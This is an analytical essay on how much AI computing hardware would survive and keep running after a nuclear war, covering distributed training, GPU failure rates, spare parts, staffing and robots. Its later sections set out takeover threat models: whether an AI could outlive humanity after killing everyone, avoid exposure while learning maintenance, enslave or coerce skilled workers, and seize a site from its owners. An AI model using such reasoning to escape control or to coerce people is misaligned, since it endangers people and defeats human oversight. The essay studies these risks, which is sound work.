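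Both projects are better evidence about surviving data centers than about homes, because the participants used servers full of AI chips. The largest companies have used their own private fiber to train a single model in more than one data center at once, as Google did with its first Gemini Ultra model and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If two or three large sites survived with a good cable between them, they could probably work together almost as well as before.

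Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines better than pretraining does. Most of the work is running the model on practice tasks. Separate servers can do this independently, and the results are text files small enough to send over almost any link. Prime Intellect tried this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems on volunteers' machines, and a central group of chips updated the weights. The volunteers' machines often used weights that were a few steps out of date, but this did little harm. The gains over the original model were modest, but that model had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

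Sending out the new weights is the slow part. It would take 11 hours for a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. A surviving group could update its servers once a day and collect attempts between updates.

### One model across many homes

Pooling home computers to run a large model is possible but slow. Petals, a project that began in 2022, gives each volunteer's computer a few of the model's layers. Every token has to pass through all the layers in order, so it travels from one computer to the next across the internet. Each hop sends only tens of kilobytes, so the delay comes from the number of hops and the time each one takes.

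Petals' developers ran BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on 14 small servers in homes and university laboratories in Europe and North America. It produced about 0.8 tokens per second, or roughly 36 words a minute, the speed of an average typist. A later version ran the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 at up to 6 tokens per second.

A trillion-weight model would need about 36 gaming cards with 16 GB each, if 14 GB on each were free for weights. With 50 milliseconds per hop:

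36 hops × 0.05 seconds = 1.8 seconds per token

That is about 25 words a minute for one agent, although several agents could use the chain at once because each card would be idle for most of the cycle. At that speed, a model would take 20 minutes to write a page of reasoning before it answered.

Moving the cards into one building would help far more than improving the internet connection. A hop on a local network takes around a millisecond, and each card needs about one more millisecond to read its part of the weights. The same 36 cards could then produce more than 10 tokens per second. They would draw perhaps 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as an H100 server. A town that had lost its data center but still had its gaming computers could run a capable model in a school, if somebody had the weights and knew how to set it up.

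Where nobody could collect the cards, each would be more useful running a smaller model on its own, which would be weaker but much faster.

### Thresholds

The estimates in this table assume that training takes one year and that the machines already have power, cooling and staff. The last row also counts experiments. Its low end is a single efficient training run of 10²⁶ operations plus 25% more for experiments, and its high end is a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations plus three times that amount for experiments.

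| Task | H100e needed | Where the machines can be |
|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of a trillion-weight model | 8 | One server |
| Run one copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 20–24 | One new server, or three older ones in the same room |
| Run 5,000 agents on long tasks | 700–2,000 | Anywhere, if each site can hold a whole copy |
| Improve an existing model by post-training | 200–2,000 | At least 200 together; the rest anywhere with a link |
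| Repeat Kimi K2's training | 240 | One site |
| Train a successor to the best models of 2026 | 10,000–100,000 | One site, or a few large ones with fast links |

Running models takes a tiny fraction of the world's computing power. Two thousand H100e is 0.005 percent of the 40 million in the world's AI data centers, and even New Zealand may have more than 2,000. Someone could still run thousands of agents after a war unless it left almost no hardware working.

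Training a successor depends on whether at least one large site stays usable. The Melbourne site, with 46,000 H100e, could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and the Batam campus, with 84,000, in about five weeks. The same number of chips might never finish it if they were spread over thousands of offices in groups of eight.

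## How fast the surviving machines would wear out

Even a site that kept its power and staff would gradually lose its chips. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts estimates that GPUs last about 5 to 7 years, after which their owner would need new ones from a supply chain that might no longer exist. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, thinks semiconductors have a working half-life of several decades, especially when unused. Branwen expects billions of processors to still work a century from now, perhaps after mild repair, so AI systems could run on the existing stock for a long time.

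The two claims imply very different numbers of working GPUs. If half of the working GPUs fail every six years, about 31,000 out of 100,000 would still work after ten years. If half fail every 30 years, about 79,000 would.

### Retired, worn out or stored

Owners usually retire a server before it breaks. Cloud companies typically spread a server's cost over five or six years, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. This economic life is close to Heninger's figure, but it would matter little after a war, because with no newer chips on sale, an old one would be worth running as long as it worked and someone could power it.

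Life under load is how long a chip lasts while hot and busy, and it matters most for a site that runs all its machines. Shelf life is how long an unused chip stays usable, and it matters for spares and unsold stock in warehouses. Branwen's claim is mainly about shelf life, but most of the published evidence is about machines under load.

### Meta's count of failures

The best-known figures come from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training its largest model of that year. The run used 16,384 H100s, and over 54 days it suffered 419 unexpected interruptions. Meta blamed 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory:

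(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 9 percent per GPU per year

Meta lists the 148 interruptions as 30.1 percent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 percent. The error is probably in the percentage, because the listed counts add up to 419. If the percentage were right, the annual rate would be about 8 percent.

The 9 percent is a rate of interruptions, and many of the GPUs involved may have worked again after a restart. Failure counts can be far higher than the number of dead chips. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites 38,236 explicit failures in three months on a system with 9,600 GPUs, or about four per GPU. The system still spent 97 percent of its time on useful training.

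Meta later had less frequent interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 in the Llama 3 run. Memory problems and faulty GPU computation caused 30 percent of the recurring job's interruptions. With eight GPUs per server, those two causes produced about 3 interruptions per 100 GPUs per year.

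Part of the improvement came from removing unreliable GPUs early, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the hardware last longer. The Meta team also expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which is nearly three times as many failures per server. If GPU faults made up the same share of those failures, the GPU failure rate would return to about 9 percent.

### How many GPUs operators replaced

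Replacement records are a better guide to permanent failures. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. Its 448 A100s, the generation before the H100, had 14,821 serious errors in 895 days, but the operators replaced only four. They replaced two of Delta's 608 H100s in 146 days. With so few cases, the true replacement rate for the H100s could be from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year.

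*Blue Waters System and Component Reliability* (Bode, King and colleagues, 2021) provides a much longer record, covering about eight years of operation of Blue Waters, an older supercomputer at the same university. The machine had 4,228 Nvidia K20X GPUs, and at most 231 of their 354 recorded faults led to a replacement. Its ordinary processors did better, with 1,525 faults but only 140 definite failures among 57,938 processors. About 0.5 percent of the memory modules failed over the period.

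| System | GPUs and period | What the figure counts | Rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s, 54 days | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3% |
| Delta | 608 H100s, 146 days | Replacements | 0.8% |
| Delta | 448 A100s, 895 days | Replacements | 0.4% |
| Blue Waters | 4,228 K20Xs, about 8 years | Replacements | At most 0.7% |
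| Titan | About 19,000 K20Xs, 6 years | First serious failure of each GPU | About 4% |

Blue Waters is strong evidence against a fixed GPU life of 5 to 7 years. If its GPUs had worn out at that age, the operators would have had to replace most of them, but they did not have to.

Load may explain part of the gap between Delta and Meta. Delta's H100s were busy only 41 percent of the time on average, while a large training run keeps nearly all its GPUs at work. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) compares two of Meta's A100 clusters over 11 months. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often in one as in the other, possibly because its jobs were more demanding.

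### The bad resistors in Titan

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, used the same GPU model as Blue Waters, but its GPUs eventually failed much more often. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*, by Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, reports that for more than two years a GPU failure stopped a job only about once a week, which is roughly 0.3 percent of the GPUs per year. Failures began to rise in July 2015. At the peak, Titan was losing 12 of its 18,688 single-GPU nodes a day, a rate of 23 percent a year.

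The fault was in the circuit boards rather than the GPU chips. Wang, Oral and colleagues explain in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that the maker had used resistors without protection against sulfur. Silver sulfide formed in them and eventually broke the circuit. The damage was permanent and could happen even to an idle GPU, as long as the power was on.

Titan's record supports Branwen's view of semiconductors but weakens the conclusion about usable machines, because the failure of a tiny part on the board can disable a chip that would otherwise have lasted for decades. It also shows that data from young clusters can miss later failures, since Titan's failure rate rose about eightyfold between its early years and its peak. About three-fifths of today's AI computing power is less than a year old, so a similar defect in a popular hardware model might not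 have shown up yet.

Heat made GPU failures worse. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) analyzed more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation and found that survival was closely tied to the details of the cooling system. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses the same data to test a method for predicting failures. Of 19,319 GPUs, 3,093 first failed with a memory error and 1,127 by losing contact with the rest of the computer. GPUs at the top of a cabinet failed more often than those at the bottom.

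### What a restart can cure

| Fault | Usual remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One flipped bit in memory | Automatic correction | Not logged individually on Delta, because the GPU corrects it |
| Two flipped bits together | Reset; the GPU switches to a spare row of memory | 17 on Delta's H100s |
| GPU's control processor stops responding | Reset or reboot | 3,857 on Delta's A100s, 3 on its H100s |
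| GPU loses contact with the server | Reset, or a technician reseats it | 10 on Delta's A100s |
| GPU will not start, or memory repair keeps failing | Replacement | 6 on Delta |
| Broken circuit on the board | Replacement | Titan's resistors |

A restart can take a long time even when it works. One memory error on Delta kept a server out of use for 19 hours, mostly because it had to be emptied and reset. Spare memory is also limited to 512 rows per GPU. Cui and colleagues found that H100s had memory errors about three times as often per GPU as A100s, which have less than half as much memory.

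The hardest faults to deal with are those that trigger no alarm. A damaged GPU may keep running but occasionally produce wrong numbers, an effect known as silent data corruption. In the 32,000-GPU job, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from wrong numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that the heavy load of training can bring out hidden defects that factory tests miss. A survivor running a finished model might notice only an occasional odd answer, but during training a single bad server can spoil the whole model.

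### How chips and boards age

Each time a chip warms and cools, its materials expand and shrink by different amounts. This strains the solder joints that connect it to the board, and after enough cycles they crack. As a rough rule, the number of cycles a joint survives falls with the square of the temperature swing, so a chip that warms by 25°C each time lasts about four times as many cycles as one that warms by 50°C. Daily blackouts would therefore shorten the hardware's life. A group with unreliable electricity might do better to run a few machines continuously from batteries than to start hundreds whenever the power came on.

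Current also wears out the microscopic wires inside a chip. Moving electrons push metal atoms along until a gap opens or two wires touch, a process called electromigration. Engineers estimate its speed with Black's equation:

Typical life = A × J⁻ⁿ × e^(E ÷ kT)

Here A is a constant for the type of wire, J is the current per unit of cross-section, n is usually between 1 and 2, E is the energy an atom needs to move, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. For a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, cooling a chip from 80°C to 60°C makes the wires last about four times as long. Electromigration needs current, so it stops while a machine is in storage.

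A cosmic ray can flip a bit in memory without damaging the hardware, but a worn cell or a broken connection between the stacked layers of a memory chip is a permanent fault. The stacks sit beside the hot processor, and their inner layers lose heat slowly.

Unpowered hardware also ages, as damp air corrodes contacts, coin batteries run down and thermal paste dries out. Solid-state drives can lose data after a few years without power, or much sooner if they are worn and hot, so a stored copy of a model's weights would be safer on several hard disks. In a dry, sealed package, a chip and its board might well last for decades, as Branwen expects.

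### Fans, pumps and other parts

A GPU has no moving parts, but the equipment that keeps it running does. The lifetimes in the table are rough engineering figures for continuous use.

| Part | What wears out | Typical life | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | Bearings | 5–10 years | Any fan that moves enough air |
| Cooling pumps | Bearings and seals | 5–10 years | Other water pumps |
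| Power supplies | Capacitors and fans | 7–15 years | Supplies of the same voltage |
| Drives | Moving parts, or memory cells | 5–10 years | Almost any other drive |
| Optical links | Lasers | 5–15 years | Copper cable over a few meters |

Capacitors, which smooth the voltage in a power supply, wear out faster at higher temperatures. A common type is rated for 5,000 hours at 105°C and lasts about twice as long for every 10°C below that. At 65°C it should last 80,000 hours, or about nine years.

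These parts caused few of Meta's interruptions. Power supplies account for 3 of the 419 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, and cooling for 2 of the 678 in the later job. Network switches and cables caused more, with 35 in the Llama 3 run. But the machines were fairly new, technicians maintained them, and a typical server has extra fans and power supplies, so it can keep running if one fails. Ten years after a war, any of these things might no longer be true.

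Good maintenance can keep hard disks going for a long time. Blue Waters had 17,712 of them, and its staff removed fewer than ten a month for failures or warning signs, about 0.7 percent a year. The rate had hardly risen after eight years.

### The decay calculation

If working chips fail at a constant rate, the number left after t years is:

Chips left = chips at the start × e^(−rate × t)

At 9 percent a year, 100,000 chips shrink to 100,000 × e^(−0.9), or about 41,000, in ten years.

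| Failures per working chip per year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95,000 | 90,000 | 82,000 | 69 years |
| 3% | 86,000 | 74,000 | 55,000 | 23 years |
| 9% | 64,000 | 41,000 | 17,000 | 8 years |
| 20% | 37,000 | 14,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 years |

A reasonable range for permanent GPU failures after a war is 1 to 9 percent a year, with 3 percent as the middle figure. Data from Delta and Blue Waters suggest less than 1 percent, but survivors would have dirtier power, worse cooling and less skilled help. The 9 percent from the Llama 3 run is a cautious upper figure because it includes faults that a restart fixed. The last row is close to the failure rate of Titan's older GPUs, which was still about 20 percent a year after the worst period had passed. A hidden defect could cause a similar failure rate in one model of chip, though probably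 not in all models at once.

The Melbourne site, with 46,000 H100e, would have about 34,000 left after ten years at the middle rate. Even at 9 percent a year, it would take 17 years to fall below 10,000, the low end of what training a successor to today's best models would require. But a constant rate is less believable over such long periods, because parts of the same age tend to wear out together.

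### Taking parts from dead servers

An eight-GPU server is complete only while all eight GPUs work. If each GPU fails at a rate of 3 percent a year, the chance that all eight last ten years is e^(−0.03 × 8 × 10), or 9 percent. Moving working GPUs from damaged servers into others keeps many more servers complete. The table starts with 12,500 servers and assumes that only GPUs fail.

| GPU failures per year | Working GPUs after 10 years | Complete servers, no swapping | Complete servers, with swapping |
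|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90,000 | 5,600 | 11,300 |
| 3% | 74,000 | 1,100 | 9,300 |
| 9% | 41,000 | 9 | 5,100 |

Incomplete servers would still be useful. Seven H100s have 560 GB of memory between them, enough to hold a trillion-weight model at 4 bits per weight with room for a few agents. Six have only 480 GB, which is too little.

Most broken servers would still contain working parts. According to *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Meta identified 40 servers in its two A100 clusters that kept causing failures. GPUs were the cause in 28 percent of cases, ordinary memory modules in 21 percent and power supplies in 5 percent. The working parts from one such server could keep several others running.

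Newer equipment is harder to reuse in this way. In Nvidia's large liquid-cooled systems, the unit of repair is becoming the whole rack instead of the server. At a failure rate of 3 percent a year, a rack of 72 GPUs has about a 12 percent chance of running for a year without a GPU failing. The rack can keep working with some GPUs switched off, but the chips are soldered to large boards, so a technician would have to replace a whole board to replace one GPU.

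### Running cooler and storing spares

Lowering a GPU's power limit reduces its temperature and usually cuts its speed by a smaller percentage than its electricity use. Suppose that heat causes two-thirds of a 9 percent annual failure rate, and that running 20°C cooler cuts heat-related failures to a quarter of their previous rate. The total rate would fall to 4.5 percent, and 64,000 of 100,000 chips would still work after ten years instead of 41,000.

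Keeping chips in storage also helps. Peacetime reserves are small. *LLM360 K2* (2025), for example, describes a training run on 60 servers, with four spares, that had hardware trouble almost every week. After a war, an electricity shortage might leave most machines switched off anyway, and these could serve as spares. The next table assumes that 9 percent of running chips fail each year unless they are cooled, and that 1 percent of stored chips do. The 1 percent figure is a guess.

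| How the owner uses 100,000 chips | Working after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all of them | 64,000 | 41,000 | 17,000 |
| Runs all of them 20°C cooler | 80,000 | 64,000 | 41,000 |
| Runs 50,000 and stores the rest | 76,000 | 52,000 | 21,000 |
| Runs 10,000 and stores the rest | 91,000 | 83,000 | 67,000 |

The last two rows include chips still in storage. An owner who ran 50,000 chips could replace every failure for about ten and a half years. An owner who ran only 10,000 could do so for 69 years, or 46 if stored chips failed at 3 percent.

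If chips wear out only through use, putting them in storage hardly changes the total amount of computing they can do, but spreads it over a longer time. This could help an AI a lot if it had to wait decades for new chip factories, but would help little if it needed to train a new model quickly.

### When one part runs out

Swapping parts works only while every necessary part is available:

Working servers = the smallest of (surviving parts of each type ÷ number needed per server)

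The failure rates in this example are invented. It again starts with 12,500 servers, with no spares and one cooling pump for each.

| Part | Failures per year | Servers it could supply after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplies (six fitted, four needed) | 5% | 11,400 |
| Main boards | 2% | 10,200 |
| GPUs | 3% | 9,300 |
| Cooling pumps | 15% | 2,800 |

The site had enough GPUs for 9,300 servers but could run only 2,800 because it had too few suitable pumps. If someone adapted ordinary water pumps, the number of GPUs would become the limit.

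Titan's operators faced a similar shortage in peacetime. Nvidia no longer made the K20X, so they could not replace every GPU and instead replaced those most likely to fail, based on each one's age, location and exposure to heat. Nvidia's predictions of which GPUs would fail were more than 90 percent accurate at their peak. The operators eventually obtained about 9,500 replacements, then gave the largest jobs priority on the newer GPUs. Survivors could sort their machines in the same way, but they could not order new ones.

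A competent workshop could improvise fans, pumps and perhaps power supplies, but it could not make GPUs, their memory stacks or the chips inside network switches. The supply of those parts would ultimately limit how many machines could keep running until somebody built new chip factories.

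## Who would keep the machines running

A data center needs people to install spare parts, but repairs are only a small part of the work. Technicians replace server parts and cables. Electricians and mechanics look after the transformers, generators, pumps and chillers. Guards control who comes in, and other staff order and store supplies. Many more people work off-site to provide electricity, fuel, water and parts.

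Replacing chips takes little labor. At the middle failure rate of 3 percent a year, a site with 100,000 GPUs would lose about eight a day. If each replacement took three hours, including tests, three technicians working eight-hour shifts could keep up.

Supplying fuel is a much bigger job. Ten thousand H100e need about 12 megawatts, and diesel generators would burn roughly 75,000 liters a day to supply that, which is more than two tanker trucks can carry. A single H100 server needs only about 100 liters a day, which someone could bring in a pickup truck. Some of the largest campuses have gas turbines on site, which need no trucks but depend on a pipeline, its compressor stations and the wells that supply it.

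### Staffing at real sites

Company representatives told JLARC, the Virginia legislature's auditor, that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors. George Mason University (2026) repeats the figure and describes a finished data center as "deliberately low-labor".

Estimates for AI campuses vary far more. The minimum guarantee for Abilene in January 2025 was 57 jobs, but one of the developers expected more than 100, including turbine operators (Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Oracle, which runs the site, now gives much higher numbers. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, puts the usual workforce at more than a thousand per site. Oracle (2025) promises more than 1,600 jobs at the campus in neighboring Shackelford County. In New Mexico, Oracle doubled its job forecast for a campus called Project Jupiter (Albuquerque Journal,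 *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections*).

| Site | Permanent jobs | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical Virginia data center | About 50 | JLARC |
| All of Microsoft's Texas data centers | 325 in 2024; 791 expected by the end of 2026 | Advisor Perspectives |
| Abilene, first phase | 57 guaranteed; more than 100 expected | Advisor Perspectives |
| Project Jupiter, New Mexico | Up to 750, later up to 1,500 | Albuquerque Journal |
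| Shackelford County, Texas | More than 1,600 | Oracle |

Oracle's totals are plausible for such large sites, although it has a reason to give high figures because its projects need local approval. The eight buildings in Abilene cover about 4 million square feet, so at the Virginia ratio they would need 800 people, or one for every 1,300 H100e.

The technicians who keep a data center running have to live nearby. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle advertised at least 35 technician jobs in Abilene and required applicants to live within 50 miles. That puts many of them close to Dyess Air Force Base, so fallout that closed the data center campus could also kill its staff or drive them from their homes.

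A site could manage with fewer people after a war. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for sleep, days off and illness. Keeping a server technician, an electrician, a mechanic and two guards on duty at all times would take 25 people. Running a small hydroelectric plant, its power line, a workshop and deliveries might take another 35. On these rough assumptions, 60 people could run 10,000 H100e for as long as they had spare parts and others supplied their food.

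### What robots can do in 2026

Meta has gone further than most companies in testing robots for this work, and WIRED described its trials in August 2026. Machines that move heavy racks and track inventory already operate at several sites, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians*. In newer trials of maintenance work, two-armed robots called Watney have practiced cabling in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025. Meta is also testing a robotic arm that switches servers off and on, and machines at its Prometheus campus in Ohio that take components out and plug them back in.

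The robots are slower than technicians and work under supervision. According to tbreak, they must sometimes stop to recharge, have trouble with cables on the floor, and need people to open doors and guide them between buildings. The camera on the inventory robot cannot distinguish red indicator lights from green ones. Even so, one Meta worker thought a good cable-swapping robot could take over as much as 80 percent of the work in some jobs.

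Reseating parts and restarting would fix many of the faults that stop a GPU, so even these limited robots could keep a hall running longer without people. None of the reported trials covers rebuilding a pump, repairing a generator or climbing a utility pole. Doors and floor cables are easier obstacles to remove, because a company could design a new building around its robots.

Humanoid robots might eventually do the rest, but few work in data centers. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reports that an American company planned to put humanoids in its own Michigan data center, with the first 30 due in the third quarter. Even in warehouses, where the work is simpler, the numbers are small. The logistics company GXO aims to deploy up to 1,000 over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik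 plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

A data center can also do without repairs for a while. In 2018 Microsoft sank a sealed container of 855 servers off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years. Only 6 failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. The servers had ordinary processors, which are more reliable than AI chips, and people on shore kept the electricity flowing. The experiment suggests that an unattended data center would usually stop because it lost power or cooling, long before most of its servers broke.

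### Could an AI survive without people?

Jeffrey Heninger, writing for AI Impacts, argues that an AI would doom itself by killing everyone. He grants that a very capable AI might work out how to run power plants and make chips. But it could not be sure without trying, and if it killed the people first, its survival would depend on untested skills. Capable robot hands would not remove the risk, since most people have capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn.

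Practicing beforehand could expose the AI. Heninger thinks people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could try to persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but there are many of them, and they live in many countries.

One reader replied that Heninger had not tried to solve the problem from the AI's side and so had missed obvious partial remedies. An important one is that the AI may not have to practice in secret, since it could become good at maintenance by doing what its owners asked. Companies want to automate data centers and chip factories to save money, and Meta is already paying for robots to learn the work.

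After a nuclear war, many electricians, mechanics and engineers would still be alive, so the AI could use their skills instead of its own. It would then depend on how they behaved, which it also could not test in advance. The argument about chips is harder to answer, because a large war would probably stop chip production even if most of the engineers survived.

Gwern Branwen has answered a similar claim by arguing that an AI needs only one working place to start from, and that it would inherit a planet full of chips, solar panels and other equipment people left behind. It could prepare by storing energy or building its own power stations. Branwen does not expect this to be an AI's first choice, and compares it to chemotherapy, which is a real option but worse than not having cancer.

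Some of the power sources Branwen mentions would help less than they seem to. Radioisotope generators, which power spacecraft, can last for decades, but a typical one produces a few hundred watts at most, and a single H100 GPU draws 700. A nuclear power plant usually shuts down when it loses its connection to the grid, and then needs electricity to cool its fuel. Hydroelectric plants are more promising because some can start without outside power and run for weeks with little attention.

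Solar panels last for decades, but most are wired to switch off when the grid fails, so someone would have to change the equipment that connects them. If panels produce a fifth of their rated power on average, 10,000 H100e would need 60 megawatts of panels, plus batteries holding about 170 megawatt-hours to get through a 14-hour night. Soot in the stratosphere would raise both figures.

After a nuclear war, survivors would also be using the electricity and guarding the fuel, which nobody would do if everyone had died. Hospitals, farms, armies and frightened households would all want the same generators, panels and batteries, and would usually be closer to them than the AI's helpers. Branwen's one working place may well exist, but the AI would have to get it from its owners and then hold it.

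Another participant in the same discussion thought the infrastructure would not have to last long. By the time an AI could kill everyone, its software would probably be improving fast enough to double in efficiency a few more times within perhaps weeks or months. That would let it design the robots or tiny machines it needed.

Wear is not the obstacle. If 9 percent of the chips failed every year, software would need to become only about 10 percent more efficient each year to make up for the loss. Algorithms have recently improved many times faster. However, a war would probably slow research on algorithms, and the surviving computers might not have reliable power during the months when the AI needed it.

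Even with better software, the AI would also need motors, batteries, magnets, machine tools and a factory with working suppliers to produce robots. Someone else in the discussion put the minimum at a data center, a power plant, a robot factory and a few dozen robots as capable as people. A large nuclear war would probably spare many data centers and power plants, but robot factories are far fewer and buy parts from all over the world. Tiny self-copying machines could avoid most of these problems, but nobody has built any that could maintain a data center.

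### Self-sufficient AI

In a conversation, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about when AI systems could become self-sufficient, meaning that they would keep multiplying even if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks this could happen within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median estimate is about fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

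They differ partly over what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. Factories already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so better software could make many existing robots useful. Cotra expects AI companies to automate chip production as soon as they can, because the chip shortage limits their growth. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years.

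Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it. A person can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out would cost too much to run. Lee also points to Starship, whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches. When he wrote about the company, its robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still hadn't spread everywhere.

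Lee also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because the workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out what was missing by experiment.

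The time needed depends heavily on the number of robots. If factories made 10,000 humanoids this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made a million in about seven years, 10 million in ten and 100 million in a little over thirteen. If output tripled every year, they would reach 100 million in nine years. Cotra's ten years are therefore possible if several million robots are enough or production grows very fast. Lee talks of 100 million to a billion robots, and expects making them to take 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a prototype with all the necessary abilities.

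These totals assume that no robot breaks. A million robots that lasted two years each would need half a million replacements a year to keep their number steady, so Lee's concern about repairs matters as much as the growth rate.

So far, Meta's trials look more like the future Lee expects. He thinks companies will use specialized robots for 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than a robot that can do everything. Lee says he would change his mind if the number of humanoids rose quickly, even if they were not very good. Cotra would become more doubtful if machines stopped taking over tasks in the chip and power industries.

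An AI may need less to survive a war than to prosper. In a later essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines could produce anything in an industry without people, however slowly. No major industry has reached it. Even on modern farms, output would fall to zero if nobody could work there. An AI that reached adequacy in chips, power and robots could in theory outlast its existing hardware, but it would need working factories in all three industries, and a war could close any of them.

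Cotra's definition depends on what people have installed as well as on what AI can do. An AI might be clever enough to run the whole chain but have too few robots in the right places. If a nuclear war broke out in December 2026, there would be only a few thousand or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, most of them not very useful. That is far too few to run mines, power stations and chip factories, so an AI would have to rely on people.

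### People working under AI direction

Cotra and Lee agree that a partly human system could come much earlier. People would wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI would use the video to tell them what to do. A worker could then replace a pump without being an engineer. Lee thinks this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything affordably, though he hopes people would refuse to live that way.

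Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep the machines running. Cotra suggests that thousands might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, and at one point guesses tens of millions. He reasons that jobs no robot can do are scattered all over the world. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there to do what the machines cannot. Others have to climb poles and crawl through narrow spaces to connect cables.

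Cotra's guess for the number of people needed today, with current robots, is also tens of millions. Only a tiny share of them work in data centers, and the others mine, make chips, run power stations or supply the people who do. At one worker for every 1,300 H100e, about 30,000 people could staff all the world's AI data centers, although small, old sites probably need more workers per H100e.

The distinction matters after a nuclear war because an AI could run for years on existing hardware. It would need tens of millions of people to keep growing in number, but perhaps only the crew of 60 to run 10,000 H100e while the spare parts lasted. With families, farmers and others to support them, the community might number several hundred. Cotra points out that an AI that needs only hundreds or thousands of people could rely on a small group of volunteers or coerced workers. That may already be true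 for a single site with a slowly shrinking stock of chips.

Having an AI direct untrained people would help most where the specialists had died or fled. It would be harder for dangerous work, such as repairing high-voltage equipment, where one misunderstanding can kill. If the AI's own servers had lost power, the people restarting them would need instructions from another working copy, perhaps on a laptop or at a different site.

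### What survivors might do with the machines

Utility workers have gone back to work after major disasters. In Hiroshima, electricity returned to part of the city the day after the atomic bombing, and some streetcars ran again within three days. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, staff restarted the plant's three undamaged reactors, and the last of these ran until 2000. In both cases the rest of the country could send help, which might not be possible after a war between nuclear powers.

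Survivors would have good reasons to run some AI. A town that had lost its doctors could ask a model about infections and burns, and its mechanics could ask how to make a missing part. Governments would want models for planning, intelligence and weapons. In a war aimed at nuclear forces, most institutions would survive, so cloud companies might keep operating under emergency orders, serving the armed forces first. A country that had stayed out of the war might run all its machines.

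Running AI agents that give useful advice takes very few machines. A hundred H100 servers, or 800 H100e, could run about 2,000 agents on 1.5 megawatts. The new owners of a site with 100,000 H100e could switch off everything else, more than 99 percent of the hardware, and still get most of what they wanted. The 800 H100e left running would be far fewer than the 10,000 or more that an AI would need to train a successor to today's best models.

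Rationing would also push them in this direction. The 12 megawatts that 10,000 H100e need could supply tens of thousands of homes if each had only a refrigerator and a few lights. The 75,000 liters of diesel that would run those chips for a day could plow nearly 4,000 hectares of farmland. A hungry region would probably put the harvest first, unless the computers did something urgent, such as running its defenses.

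People might seize a data center mainly for its generators, batteries and fuel, which would be valuable almost anywhere. One gas plant at Prometheus, the campus near Columbus, has a capacity of 200 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 homes. Epoch AI found from infrared video that turbines with about 139 megawatts of that capacity were running at the end of August 2026. If gas still reached the plant, the authorities in Columbus would have an obvious use for its electricity.

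Capturing a complicated plant does not guarantee that it will keep working. Russian soldiers seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and its Ukrainian staff went on working under armed guard. They kept the reactors safe, but the last one stopped supplying power six months later, after repeated damage to the plant's power lines. An AI that depended on captive technicians would face the same problem, since holding the building would not protect the power lines and pipes outside.

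Some communities would want the machines off. Data centers already have local opponents, who have mostly objected to the centers' use of power and water. Residents filed two lawsuits over public financing for Project Jupiter, and Epoch AI notes that Lordstown, Ohio, has banned future data centers. After a war, opponents would have stronger reasons. They might believe that AI had helped cause it, or fear that a running data center would attract another missile.

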